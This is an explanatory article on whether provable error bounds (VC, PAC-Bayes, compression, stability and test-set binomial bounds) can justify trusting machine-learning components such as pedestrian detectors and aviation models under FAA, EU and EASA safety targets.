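# Provable error bounds as a standard for trusting machine learning in safety-critical systems

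## What an error bound claims and what a safety target asks for

A provable error bound is a mathematical statement that limits how often, or by how much, a machine-learning model errs, provided certain assumptions hold. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting adjustable numbers to examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Automated cars already use such models for much of their perception, and engineers are working out how to certify them for aircraft. Both industries have long had to show that dangerous failures are rare enough. A proved limit on how often a learned component is wrong could provide that evidence, depending on what the limit measures and what safety engineers require.

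### The errors of a pedestrian detector

Take a neural network that receives pictures from a car's front camera and answers either "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". Imagine every picture the camera will deliver in service, each kind as frequent as it will be on the real roads. That is a probability distribution, and software engineers know it as the operational profile. The detector's *true error*, or risk, is the probability that it answers wrongly on a picture from this distribution. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write it as a sum over all possible inputs x:

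true error = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] · O(x)

N(x) is the network's answer, f(x) the right answer and O(x) the probability that x occurs. The bracket equals 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. They point out that the same quantity already exists in IEC 61508, a general safety standard for electronic control systems, as the probability of failure on demand. They also note that part of the error may be impossible for any model to remove. For example, if two people disagree about whether a grey smudge is a person, no network can agree with both.

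Nobody can compute the sum, because nobody has all the pictures. Developers can compute an *empirical error*, the share of wrong answers on a given set of examples. For example, 40 mistakes on 10,000 labelled pictures give an empirical error of 0.4%. The error on the training pictures, called the training error, is usually lower than the true error, because training adjusts the network to get those pictures right. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the true error and the training error. A network that had memorised its training set could have a training error of zero and a true error of 30%.

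A *generalisation bound* is an upper limit on that gap, or on the true error itself. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give the typical form. For any δ above zero, with probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in the class H satisfies

true error(h) ≤ empirical error(h) + f(H, D, δ)

D is the training set. The last term is a penalty that generally grows with the variety of functions in H and shrinks as data accumulate. If the penalty is 3 percentage points, the detector with 0.4% training error has a true error of at most 3.4%. If the penalty is 100 points, the bound is correct but *vacuous*, meaning that it is uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 100%. A bound that is not vacuous can still be useless. On a yes-or-no task, a coin flip is wrong half the time, so a proved limit of 60% is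 no reason to prefer the network to the coin. Kaindl and Kramer report that bounds from classical learning theory do not work for deep networks because the networks' capacity is too large, even though they often do very well on new data.

### "With probability at least 1 − δ"

The finished claim is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true error is at most ε. The probability concerns the sample of pictures, which is one of many the developers might have collected. Most samples are fairly typical, but a few, by bad luck, contain hardly any of the pictures on which the detector fails, and the ε computed from them is too low. The *confidence parameter* δ is an upper limit on the chance of that. With δ = 0.05, if a thousand teams each gathered a fresh sample and computed a bound by the same method, an average of at most 50 would publish a false bound, and none of those teams could tell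 from its own sample that its bound was false.

The distribution stays fixed, with the same roads, weather and camera. If the team tests a finished detector on new pictures, the detector is fixed too, and its true error is a single unknown number. Only ε varies with the sample. A bound from the training data is harder to obtain because different pictures would have produced a different network, so the inequality above has to hold for every model in H at once.

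Once the sample has been drawn, nothing random remains, so "The true error is at most 3.4%" is either true or false. The 95% describes how reliably the method produces true bounds. Concluding that this particular detector has a 95% chance of being good would require prior odds on how good detectors are, which the bound does not use.

The bound also applies only to the average error, so it guarantees nothing about any single prediction. Suppose 2% of the pictures are taken at dusk, and the detector is wrong on half of those and right on all the others. Its true error is 0.02 × 0.5 = 1%, so a bound of 1% holds, but a pedestrian who steps out at dusk has only a 50% chance of being detected. Many patterns of mistakes produce the same average, including one in which every mistake involves the people who are hardest to see. A simple count of errors also gives a missed pedestrian the same weight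 as a false alarm. Developers can make the average more relevant by weighting misses more heavily, but the bound still won't apply to individual predictions.

### Independent draws from one distribution

All of this assumes that the data and the inputs seen in operation come from the same distribution, and that each example is drawn from it independently. Statisticians call this "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed.

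Driving data don't fit well with the assumption that samples are independent and drawn from the same distribution. A camera records many frames a second, so a hundred successive frames of a man at a crossing are nearly identical. If the detector misses him in the first, it will probably miss him in most of the rest. Ten thousand frames from 50 drives may therefore provide evidence closer to that of 50 independent draws than 10,000. Good engineering practice also tends to break the assumption of a shared distribution. Kaindl and Kramer want developers to collect more data when their bound is too weak, above all edge cases and near misses. They concede that this may invalidate the assumption, since hand-picked cases no longer appear at their natural frequency. A team can avoid this problem by computing the bound on a separate held-out sample collected at natural frequency.

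*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution the data came from and the one the system meets in use. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, traces it to several causes. Training data may leave out some operating conditions, as when a model trained on clear photographs of stop signs meets signs in harsh weather. Simulated scenes differ from real ones. The mix of cases can also change. Models tend to reach a low overall error by doing worse on rare cases, so the error rises when those cases become common. The report's example is a medical imaging system that moves from a university hospital to one with a very different set of patients. Similarly, if the dusk-blind detector is used in a northern city in winter, where dusk makes up 20% of the pictures, it errs on 10% of all pictures with the same weights. The 1% bound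 is still correct for the original distribution, but it doesn't apply to the one the car now meets.

Nobody can rule out all of this beforehand. Roads are what the National Academies call an open world, where new kinds of vehicles and objects keep appearing even under the conditions the designers planned for. Their report finds that the assumptions behind detecting them cannot be checked before deployment.

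### How safety engineers state their demands

Safety engineers start by listing the *hazards*, such as a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian, then grade each by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. The international definition of risk that Kaindl and Kramer cite combines these two factors. Engineers tolerate a lower rate of occurrence for more severe harms, and they usually state that rate per hour of operation or per mile.

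Civil aviation has an unusually explicit scale for safety targets. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for large aeroplanes from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, sorts failure conditions by their effects and limits the average probability of each per flight hour. A "major" condition, which significantly reduces safety margins, may have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁵ or less. The limit is on the order of 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" condition, which could kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one, which means multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aeroplane. The FAA describes this last limit, one occurrence in a billion flight hours, as a condition nobody expects to happen in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of a type.

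The FAA requires more than that figure. It generally considers a purely numerical analysis insufficient because the inputs are uncertain, and it separately requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe. If a regulator counts a wrong answer from a learned component as a failure, even a very low error bound could not justify a design in which one wrong answer can crash the aeroplane.

Road vehicles have a looser target. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, suggests in a footnote an "indicative" 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the law but not this one. At the indicative rate, ten thousand vehicles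 operating ten hours a day would be involved in roughly one death every 100 days, or ten million hours of operation. The binding requirement is the absence of "unreasonable risk", which the 2022 regulation defines as risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Missed detections count towards this risk even when no part of the car has failed.

That comparison applies within the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. The manufacturer sets the ODD's boundaries, such as limits on rain, fog, light, road type and area, and the vehicle has to recognise when it reaches them and stop safely. An ODD lists which conditions may occur but not how often each one does, so it doesn't specify the distribution in an error bound. If two taxi firms run identical cars in the same ODD, one mostly at noon and the other mostly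 at night, the same detector will have a different true error at each firm. The vehicle can also misjudge whether it is inside the ODD. The National Academies point out that a car that uses a learned vision system to recognise fog will sometimes get it wrong.

Bounds and targets also come in different units. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a true error of one in 10,000 per picture means 3.6 wrong answers an hour on average. Nearly all of them may be harmless, because the next picture is right or another sensor catches the object, but an unbroken run of misses on one pedestrian may not be. To get from errors per picture to deaths per hour, an analyst has to know how errors cluster and how the rest of the car responds to them. Kaindl and Kramer propose calculating each hazard's probability using the error bound instead of the raw measured error, then comparing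 the result with the tolerable hazard rate. They offer this as a vision and do not work it through for a real vehicle.

A *safety case* organizes such evidence, along with claims and arguments, to support the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, is built on this method. So are the first global rules for driverless vehicles, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The law firm Sidley noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft contained no quantitative performance requirements. An error bound would support one of many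 claims in a safety case, and someone would still have to argue that the test pictures resemble the streets where the vehicle will drive.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not reach a learned component

Assurance for conventional software relies on tracing each written requirement to the lines of code that fulfil it and the tests that exercise them. For example, a reviewer might trace the requirement that the brake lights come on within a set time after the driver presses the pedal. A pedestrian detector consists of a great many fitted numbers, with no lines of code for "pedestrian". The National Academies observe that its specification is in effect its set of training examples, which is always incomplete. No one knows how to define, in terms of pixels, what it means for an image to contain a car. Testing methods borrowed from conventional software have a similar problem. Bensalem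 and colleagues argue that neurons lack the clear meaning that program variables have, so measuring how many of them a test activates may have little to do with whether the network is safe.

Kaindl and Kramer note that the software part of IEC 61508 does not require an error rate for conventional software, and that ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, relies on rigorous development to make the remaining risk acceptable. A proved error rate for a learned component would be more than regulators ask of ordinary code, and it would also stand in for a kind of rigour that is not possible with such a component.

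### Four forms of guarantee

A limit on average error is only one of the things that researchers know how to prove about a model.

| Form | What it gives for the detector | What it quantifies over | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case statistical | True error is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ | All inputs together, weighted by how often they occur | Independent draws; same distribution in use |
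| Per-prediction coverage | Each output is a set that contains the true answer with, say, 99% probability | Repeated predictions on new inputs | Past and new examples are interchangeable, as i.i.d. draws are |
| Worst-case over a region | The answer is the same for every input within distance r of a given picture | Every point in the region, however unlikely | A sound verifier; a deployed network that matches the analysed one |
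| Group-wise | Error or coverage meets its limit in each listed group | Each group separately | Enough data per group; a stable distribution inside each group |

Coverage suits tasks with many possible answers. In the National Academies' example, a system predicts a set of places where a pedestrian may be heading and gives it a probability of 0.99, which is correct if such sets contain the real destination 99% of the time. That 99% is a frequency over many pedestrians, even though each set is for one. If children make up 5% of pedestrians, a system whose sets always contain the destination for adults, but only 80% of the time for children, still reaches 99% overall.

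The worst-case form does not use probability, so it holds even against an adversary who picks the most damaging input in the region. But the regions are small, and typically contain only pictures that differ from the original by a limited change in pixel values. The National Academies call this highly restrictive and add that the methods do not scale to large networks. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, similarly objects that practical disturbances come from rain, fog and physical changes to the scene. A stable answer can also be wrong. If a detector misses a woman in one picture, the method can certify that it will miss her in every other picture in the region.

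Group-wise guarantees are the natural remedy for the dusk problem. The National Academies recommend checking performance scenario by scenario, with lower error rates where mistakes do more harm. A limit that holds in every group still holds overall when the mix of groups changes. If the error in each group g satisfies e_g ≤ ε, then for any shares w_g that add up to 1, the overall error Σ w_g·e_g is also at most ε, whether dusk makes up 2% of the pictures or 20%. The guarantee doesn't cover changes within a group or situations that nobody listed. It also requires more data, because each group needs its own sample. For k separate bounds to hold together with confidence 1 − δ, the simplest method is to prove each one at the stricter level δ/k.

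## Theory: bounds computed from the training data

Developers can compute an average-case bound from the same pictures used to train the detector, so they don't have to hold any back for testing. This helps when labelled examples are scarce. But because training fitted the detector to those pictures, developers have to add a penalty to the training error to get a bound. The main theories of generalisation differ in how they calculate this penalty.

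### Counting the candidate models

Suppose the team finished the detector before anyone collected the pictures. The detector then gets each of the n pictures wrong with the same unknown probability, like a biased coin landing heads. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits the chance that the measured share of mistakes is far too low:

P(true error − empirical error > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

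With 10,000 pictures, the chance of underestimating the true error by more than 1.22 percentage points is at most about 5%.

This fails once the pictures are used to choose the detector. If 1,000 detectors each answer by tossing a coin for each of 20 pictures, there is a roughly 70% chance that at least one of them gets 17 or more right. That detector has an empirical error of 15% or less, but its true error is 50%.

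The remedy is to make the guarantee hold for all the candidates at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. With M candidates, the chance that any of them has a gap above ε is therefore at most M·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

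true error ≤ training error + √[(ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

*Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results* (Walker and Lomuscio, 2024) states the theorem for any loss between 0 and C, which multiplies the penalty by C. With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.2 percentage points for one candidate and 2.9 for a million.

That growth is slow, but a neural network has an enormous number of possible versions. A million 32-bit weights can take 2^32,000,000 combinations of values, so ln M is about 22 million and the penalty on 10,000 pictures is over 3,300 percentage points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 12 billion pictures. Walker and Lomuscio remove ln M by evaluating the network on a sample not used in training, which gives a test-set bound that is usually far tighter.

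### The VC bound

In theory, weights are real numbers, so M is infinite and the finite-class bound doesn't apply. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this around 1970 by counting two networks as one if they give the same yes-or-no answers on every picture in the sample.

The *VC dimension* d of a class of models is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane, d is 3. A line can separate the three corners of a triangle in every way, but no line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair. When n exceeds d, the class can label n inputs in at most (en/d)^d ways, which is far fewer than 2^n when n is much larger than d. The logarithm of that count replaces ln M in the bound.

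The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which asks applicants for quantified generalisation guarantees, prints the result in its machine-learning guidance, Concept Paper Issue 2 (2024), in this form:

generalisation gap ≤ √[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

The 2n is there because the proof compares the training set with an imaginary second sample of the same size. Constants vary between published versions. A stricter textbook form is √[(8/n)·(d·ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))], and for a VC dimension of 1,000,000 the two give quite different answers:

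| Training examples | Gap bound, EASA's form | Gap bound, stricter form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.83 | 3.68 |
| 100 million | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| 10 billion | 0.03 | 0.09 |

At these sizes, δ, the allowed chance of a false bound, hardly affects the result. Setting it to one in a million would not change the table.

A VC dimension of 1,000,000 is also modest. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a study by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, gives the VC dimension of a layered network as roughly its depth times its number of parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. A network with ten layers and 100,000 parameters would therefore have a dimension of about a million. Even if every frame counted as an independent draw, a camera taking ten pictures a second would need about 32 years of continuous driving to collect 10 billion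 frames.

### Networks that memorise noise

More data would eventually shrink the penalty, but there is a deeper reason these bounds are so loose for neural networks. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones. Ordinary image networks still learned the training labels perfectly. On a ten-class task with random labels, no classifier can have a true error below 90%, so those networks had a generalisation gap of 90 percentage points. The same architectures, trained in the same way on the real labels, did well on new images.

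The VC penalty depends only on the architecture and the number of examples, which are the same in both cases. For the bound to hold for the network that memorised noise, the penalty must be at least 90 points, and the same penalty applies to the network that learned something real. A later measure called Rademacher complexity uses the actual training images, but it doesn't help here because it measures how well a class of models can fit random labels to those images. According to EASA's study, the experiment showed that such bounds are inadequate for networks with more parameters than examples.

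A useful penalty therefore has to depend on which network training found, or on how training found it.

### PAC-Bayes: how far training moved the network

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning a small error with high probability. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. Developers compute them in four steps.

1. Before looking at the data, they choose a distribution π over weights, called the *prior*. A typical choice is a bell curve around the random starting value of each weight.
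2. They train, and end up with a second distribution ρ, called the *posterior*. This might be a bell curve around each trained weight.
3. They measure the average training error of networks drawn from ρ.
4. They calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), which is the average of ln(ρ/π) over networks drawn from ρ. It is zero if training changed nothing and grows as ρ concentrates on networks that π made unlikely.

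In the version by David McAllester that EASA's study uses, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average true error ≤ average training error + √[(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln n + 8) / (2n − 1)]

Because the prior π is independent of the data, Hoeffding's inequality applies to any network drawn from it, as it did to the detector that was finished in advance, so large gaps are rare on average across the prior. The proof then gets from π to ρ by using the fact that, for any quantity φ, the average of φ under ρ is at most KL(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under π. Choosing φ = 2n × gap² and taking the square root gives a bound of the form above. The proof doesn't need a union bound over all networks. The finite-class bound is almost a special case, since a uniform prior over M models and a posterior concentrated on one of them give a KL of exactly ln M.

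If both distributions are bell curves of width σ, the KL term is the sum of (trained weight − starting weight)² / (2σ²) over all the weights. A network that still works with a lot of noise added to its weights can have a large σ, and so a small penalty. PAC-Bayes can therefore give different bounds for two networks of the same size. Memorising random labels, for example, usually takes larger changes to the weights that noise disrupts more easily, so the penalty is usually larger.

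For example, with 60,000 training examples, an average training error of 2%, a KL of 5,000 and δ = 0.05, McAllester's formula limits the average true error to 22.5%. Matthias Seeger's version replaces the square root with an exact comparison of the training and true error rates, treated as the biases of two coins. This bound is tighter when the training error is low, and the same inputs give 13.4%.

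Dziugaite and Roy (2017) put this into practice in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They trained a network to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, then adjusted the posterior to minimise the bound. The resulting randomised network had a proven error bound of 16.1% and a measured test error of 3.4%. The bound was nearly five times the measured error but still informative, even though the network had hundreds of thousands of parameters and was trained on only 55,000 examples. With random labels, the same method correctly gave a vacuous bound.

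In *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) used a PAC-Bayes bound as the training objective and learned the prior from part of the data. On handwritten digits, their certificates came within about a percentage point of the test error, partly because of how the data was split. If half the data is used to learn a good prior and the posterior barely moves from it, the KL divergence between them is close to zero, and the other half is in effect a test set.

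The guarantee covers the average error over ρ, so strictly it applies to a detector that draws fresh random weights from ρ for every picture. For a yes-or-no task, a majority vote over ρ has at most twice the average error, because the vote can be wrong only when at least half of the networks are wrong. Certifying a product that uses a single fixed network requires a further argument.

### Compression: how short a description will do

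If a network fits in a short file, few other networks could have fitted in files that short. Developers can use this directly. They fix a coding scheme before they see the data, with no code being the beginning of another, and give each network that takes b bits a share 2^−b of the allowed failure probability δ. The shares add up to at most δ, so the union bound still works, and the penalty for a network of b bits is

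√[(b·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

With 60,000 examples, the penalty is 24 percentage points for a network of 10,000 bits and 8 for one of 1,000 bits. Both files are tiny, since 10,000 bits hold only 312 weights at the usual 32 bits per weight.

A useful bound therefore depends on compressing the network without losing much accuracy. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues did this using the network's resistance to noise. If random disturbances die out as they pass through the layers, a coarser set of weights gives nearly the same answers. The penalty falls as the layers damp noise more strongly and the network separates the classes by a wider margin. The resulting guarantee applies only to the compressed network.

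Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) combined compression with PAC-Bayes in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They trained networks within a small random subspace of the possible weights, then stored the result in as few bits as they could. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they proved an upper limit of about 58% on the error rate, compared with 90% for random guessing. Setting aside part of the data to choose the prior lowered the limit to about 17%. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and another group of colleagues extended the compression approach to models that predict the next piece of text. Their limits were better than random guessing but well above the measured loss.

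### Stability: how much one example can change

Another approach ignores the size of the network and looks at the training procedure. Suppose that replacing any one training example by another never changes the trained network's loss, on any input, by more than γ. Then no single picture has much influence, and the network can't have memorised many of them. This property is called *uniform stability*. For losses between 0 and 1, a bound by Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrak that EASA's study quotes limits the gap to

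8·√[(2γ + 1/n)·ln(8/δ)]

With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 7 percentage points even with perfect stability (γ = 0), and over 1,100 percentage points with γ = 0.2.

The hard part is finding γ. Moritz Hardt, Ben Recht and Yoram Singer proved in 2016 that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, is stable if it takes few enough steps and the steps are small enough, but their strongest results need a smooth, convex loss. A convex loss has a single valley as a function of the weights. The loss of a deep network has a much more complicated shape, so developers of deep networks have no comparable formula.

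### What the bounds gave on aircraft models

The EASA study tested about a dozen of these bounds. The team first trained six network architectures on Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes. They bounded the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the probability that a network gives to the right class falls. A network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

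The measured gap between training and test loss was at most 0.4. McAllester's bound on that gap, which holds with 95% confidence, ranged from 1.2 to 4.9 after training. Most of the other bounds were larger, some above 100. The team then cut one network down to 424,810 parameters to improve the bounds. One PAC-Bayes bound, by Olivier Catoni, fell from 14.4 to 0.8, and test accuracy fell from 91% to 89%. Even with the better bound, the loss could be as high as about 1, which corresponds to giving the right class a probability of about 37%.

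Some of the bounds in the study are not proven. The lowest bound on the smaller network, 0.54, came from the theorem by Hardt and colleagues, which assumes a convex loss, and a multi-layer network does not have one. Before training, the team also had to assume values for quantities such as γ, which they set to 0.2, so the bounds that use those values are guaranteed only if the assumptions hold.

Next came three models for aviation. One advises drones on avoiding collisions (ACAS Xu), one finds dents in photographs of aircraft skin, and one transcribes air traffic control radio. The team applied the theorems in what they call a naive way, approximating the two larger networks by simpler ones. McAllester's bound on the gap came out as follows:

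| Model | Parameters | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | about 13,000 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Dent detection | 7 million | 28,372 | 15 |
| Speech transcription | 310 million | about 1 million | 90 |

The bounds are worthless for the two larger models. The dent collection has 3,659 training images, while the team estimates that a tight bound would require more than a billion examples. Altered copies of existing images can't make up the difference because they aren't independent draws. In the clothing experiment, adding slightly rotated and shifted images also improved the test loss only up to 100,000 images in total, then made it worse.

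The collision-avoidance network has a useful bound, but it is an unusually easy case. It has few parameters and a huge amount of training data, because it is built to reproduce a table of costs that engineers already have. They could compare its output with the table, entry by entry. A small average error also does not show that the network's advice is right. The network recommends the manoeuvre with the lowest cost, and two costs may differ by as little as 1%. According to the study, errors above 0.2% on each cost could then change the recommendation.

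Bounds this loose are also an unreliable way to choose between designs, because the network with the lower bound often doesn't generalise better, even when the bounds are valid. For Fashion-MNIST, the bounds computed before training favoured the smallest fully connected network, while the team's tuning experiments favoured one with 11 layers. EASA's study also reports earlier work by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, who in 2020 compared more than 40 measures of complexity on over 10,000 trained networks. Many measures based on the size of the weights could correlate negatively with generalisation, so that networks rated as more complex did better on new data. Measures of how well a network tolerates noise in its weights, which PAC-Bayes uses, did best overall.

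### Limits that better mathematics may not remove

*Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives reason to doubt that better techniques would fix the looseness of one large family of bounds. These bounds, which include the finite-class and VC bounds, rely on uniform convergence, meaning that they show training error and true error are close for every model in a class at once. The obvious way to improve them is to shrink the class until it contains only networks that training would actually produce.

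Nagarajan and Kolter constructed tasks where even the tightest possible uniform convergence bound fails. Every network trained on these tasks has a tiny true error, but for each one there is another typical sample from the same distribution on which it gets nearly everything wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to cover that network on that sample too, so it is nearly vacuous and cannot show that the networks generalise well. These are constructed cases, so they don't prove that uniform convergence fails on every real task.

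*Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) proves more broadly that when a network has more capacity than data, no bound computed from just the training set and the trained network can be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for all learning algorithms and all data distributions. A network that fits all its training labels might be right about nearly everything else, or it might be wrong elsewhere, and the training set could be identical in both cases. The bound would then be the same in both cases, so it would be either far too high in the first or false in the second.

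Gastpar and colleagues show that no bound can be uniformly tight for an algorithm that learns certain families of tasks well, even if the bound takes the algorithm into account, as stability bounds do.

A bound could still be tight for one particular task. For a pedestrian detector, the tightness would have to come from an assumption about what roads look like, a lucky match between the prior and the task, or fresh data, which an engineer can at least check.

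### Verifying the training run

Bounds can also draw on formal verification, which proves statements about a program by reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once. Walker and Lomuscio propose finding a region of inputs where the network is provably always right and using it to shrink the statistical penalty. The larger the share p of inputs met in service that fall in this region, the smaller the penalty.

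The gain from Walker and Lomuscio's explicit formula is small. With 10,000 independent examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 1.22 percentage points if nothing is verified and still 0.87 points if the verified region covers every input, even though the true error would then be zero. They acknowledge that the formula is not optimal in that case. A simpler argument gives a better bound when the region covers nearly every input, since a network that is always right on a share p of inputs has a true error of at most 1 − p. Both bounds require knowing p. Walker and Lomuscio assume that it is known and leave its estimation to later work, but it could be very small for tiny regions around individual photographs.

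*Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) applies verification to training itself in order to bound its stability. To get usable stability bounds for neural networks, researchers had begun estimating the necessary constants numerically, but such estimates can be too low. In the paper's experiment on a simple two-dimensional task, one bound estimated this way repeatedly fell below the gap it was supposed to limit.

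Abstract Gradient Training computes how sensitive a network's loss is to changes in its training data. It follows the training run with an interval in place of each weight. After every step, the interval contains every value the weight could have had if any k or fewer training examples had been replaced with any others. Running a new input through the network with the final intervals as weights gives a lowest and a highest possible loss. The difference between the two is a proved limit on how much those replacements could have changed the loss on that input.

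That result covers only one training set, but a generalisation bound must also account for the other sets the team might have drawn. So they repeat the calculation for several values of k, up to replacing the entire training set, and multiply each result by e^(−βk), which gives less weight to more distant sets. A concentration inequality then turns the largest discounted value into a limit on the average gap. With their default β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, this step multiplies the value by about 3.9, regardless of the number of training examples.

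The method restores *soundness*, meaning that if the data are drawn independently from one distribution, the computed bound is a true upper limit with the stated confidence. It works with a loss of any shape, convex or not, and with any step size, but the intervals must stay finite even when every example changes. If the intervals become too wide, the bound is still valid but too loose to be useful. Clipping, which caps the size of the gradients in each step, helps keep them narrow.

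Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker report bounds orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods, but the networks they certified are small. For handwritten digits, they certified a network with one hidden layer of 16 units, trained on 500 examples to tell odd from even. For photographs and hate speech detection, they certified only a small classifier on top of a large model whose weights stayed fixed. The calculation takes only two to four seconds for 100 values of k, but the bounds loosen as networks get deeper because each layer widens the intervals.

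Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker's main theorem also bounds the *expected* gap, averaged over all the training sets a team might have drawn, whereas a regulator would care about the one network that goes into the vehicle. They give a bound for that network too, but it is much looser. It starts from the range of losses that could result if someone replaced the whole training set, and with 500 examples and δ = 0.05 it multiplies the width of that range by about 56. For a loss between 0 and 1, a width of 0.02 is enough to make the bound vacuous.

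## Testing: bounds computed from independent test data

A team can avoid the penalty in training-data bounds by setting some pictures aside before training and using them only once, on the finished network. The mistakes on those pictures behave like tosses of a coin whose bias is the true error, so they also yield a provable bound. A properly run test therefore comes with a theorem, which makes the common contrast between proof and testing partly false. The theorem assumes that the pictures are drawn independently from one distribution. Langford's *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (2005) describes this as the method's only unverifiable assumption.

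### From a count of mistakes to a bound

Suppose the detector's true error is p and the team tests it on n fresh pictures. The number of mistakes K then follows the binomial distribution, and the chance of seeing k or fewer is

P(K ≤ k) = Σ C(n, j)·p^j·(1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from 0 to k

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j pictures out of n. For a given k, the chance of at most k mistakes falls as the error rate p rises. The exact bound, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, is the largest p for which this chance is at least δ. The bound can be false only if the detector made so few mistakes that the chance of that many or fewer was below δ. The chance of this happening is at most δ.

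Hoeffding's inequality replaces the sum with something simpler. For any λ above zero, K ≤ k means the same as e^(−λK) ≥ e^(−λk). Markov's inequality says that a positive quantity reaches c times its average with a probability of at most 1/c, so

P(K ≤ k) ≤ e^(λk)·(1 − p + p·e^(−λ))^n

The best choice of λ turns the right-hand side into exp(−n·kl), the Chernoff bound. Here kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a coin with bias k/n and a coin with bias p. It is never smaller than 2(p − k/n)², and substituting that gives Hoeffding's exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ yields

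true error ≤ k/n + √[ln(1/δ) / 2n]

If the detector makes 200 mistakes on 10,000 test pictures, its empirical error is 2%, and the methods give these limits with 95% confidence:

| Method | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.2% |
| Chernoff | 2.4% |
| Exact binomial | 2.2% |

Hoeffding's formula gives a looser limit than the exact calculation because it allows for as much random variation as a fair coin produces, and a detector that errs 2% of the time varies much less. The gap grows as mistakes become rarer. With no mistakes in 10,000 pictures, Hoeffding's limit on the error rate is still 1.2%, while the exact limit is 0.03%.

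Langford recommends the exact calculation and warns against the common shortcut of taking the average error plus or minus two estimated standard deviations. If a classifier makes no mistakes on the test data, its estimated standard deviation is zero, so the shortcut implies that the true error is exactly zero.

These bounds don't depend on the size of the model. A network with a hundred weights and one with 310 million get the same bound if each makes 200 mistakes on the same number of pictures. This greatly helps large networks. For example, Dziugaite and Roy's PAC-Bayes bound for their randomised digit classifier was 16.1%, while its 3.4% error on the standard 10,000 test digits gives an exact 95% upper limit of about 3.7%.

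### The price of held-out data

A picture used for testing can't also be used for training. This hardly matters when data are plentiful, but Langford points out that for some natural learning problems, adding the test examples to the training set would reduce the true error from 50% to zero. Retraining the network on all the pictures after the test doesn't solve this problem, because the bound applies only to the network that the team tested.

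Training-data bounds therefore have the best chance of beating test-set bounds on small data sets. Langford compared the two approaches on eight collections of 145 to 1,428 examples, using support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest margin they can. The test-set bound used 30% of the data. A PAC-Bayes training-data bound gave useful limits but was not competitive with the test-set bound, even when it used all the data. With decision trees, a simpler training-data bound sometimes beat the test-set bound on the smaller collections.

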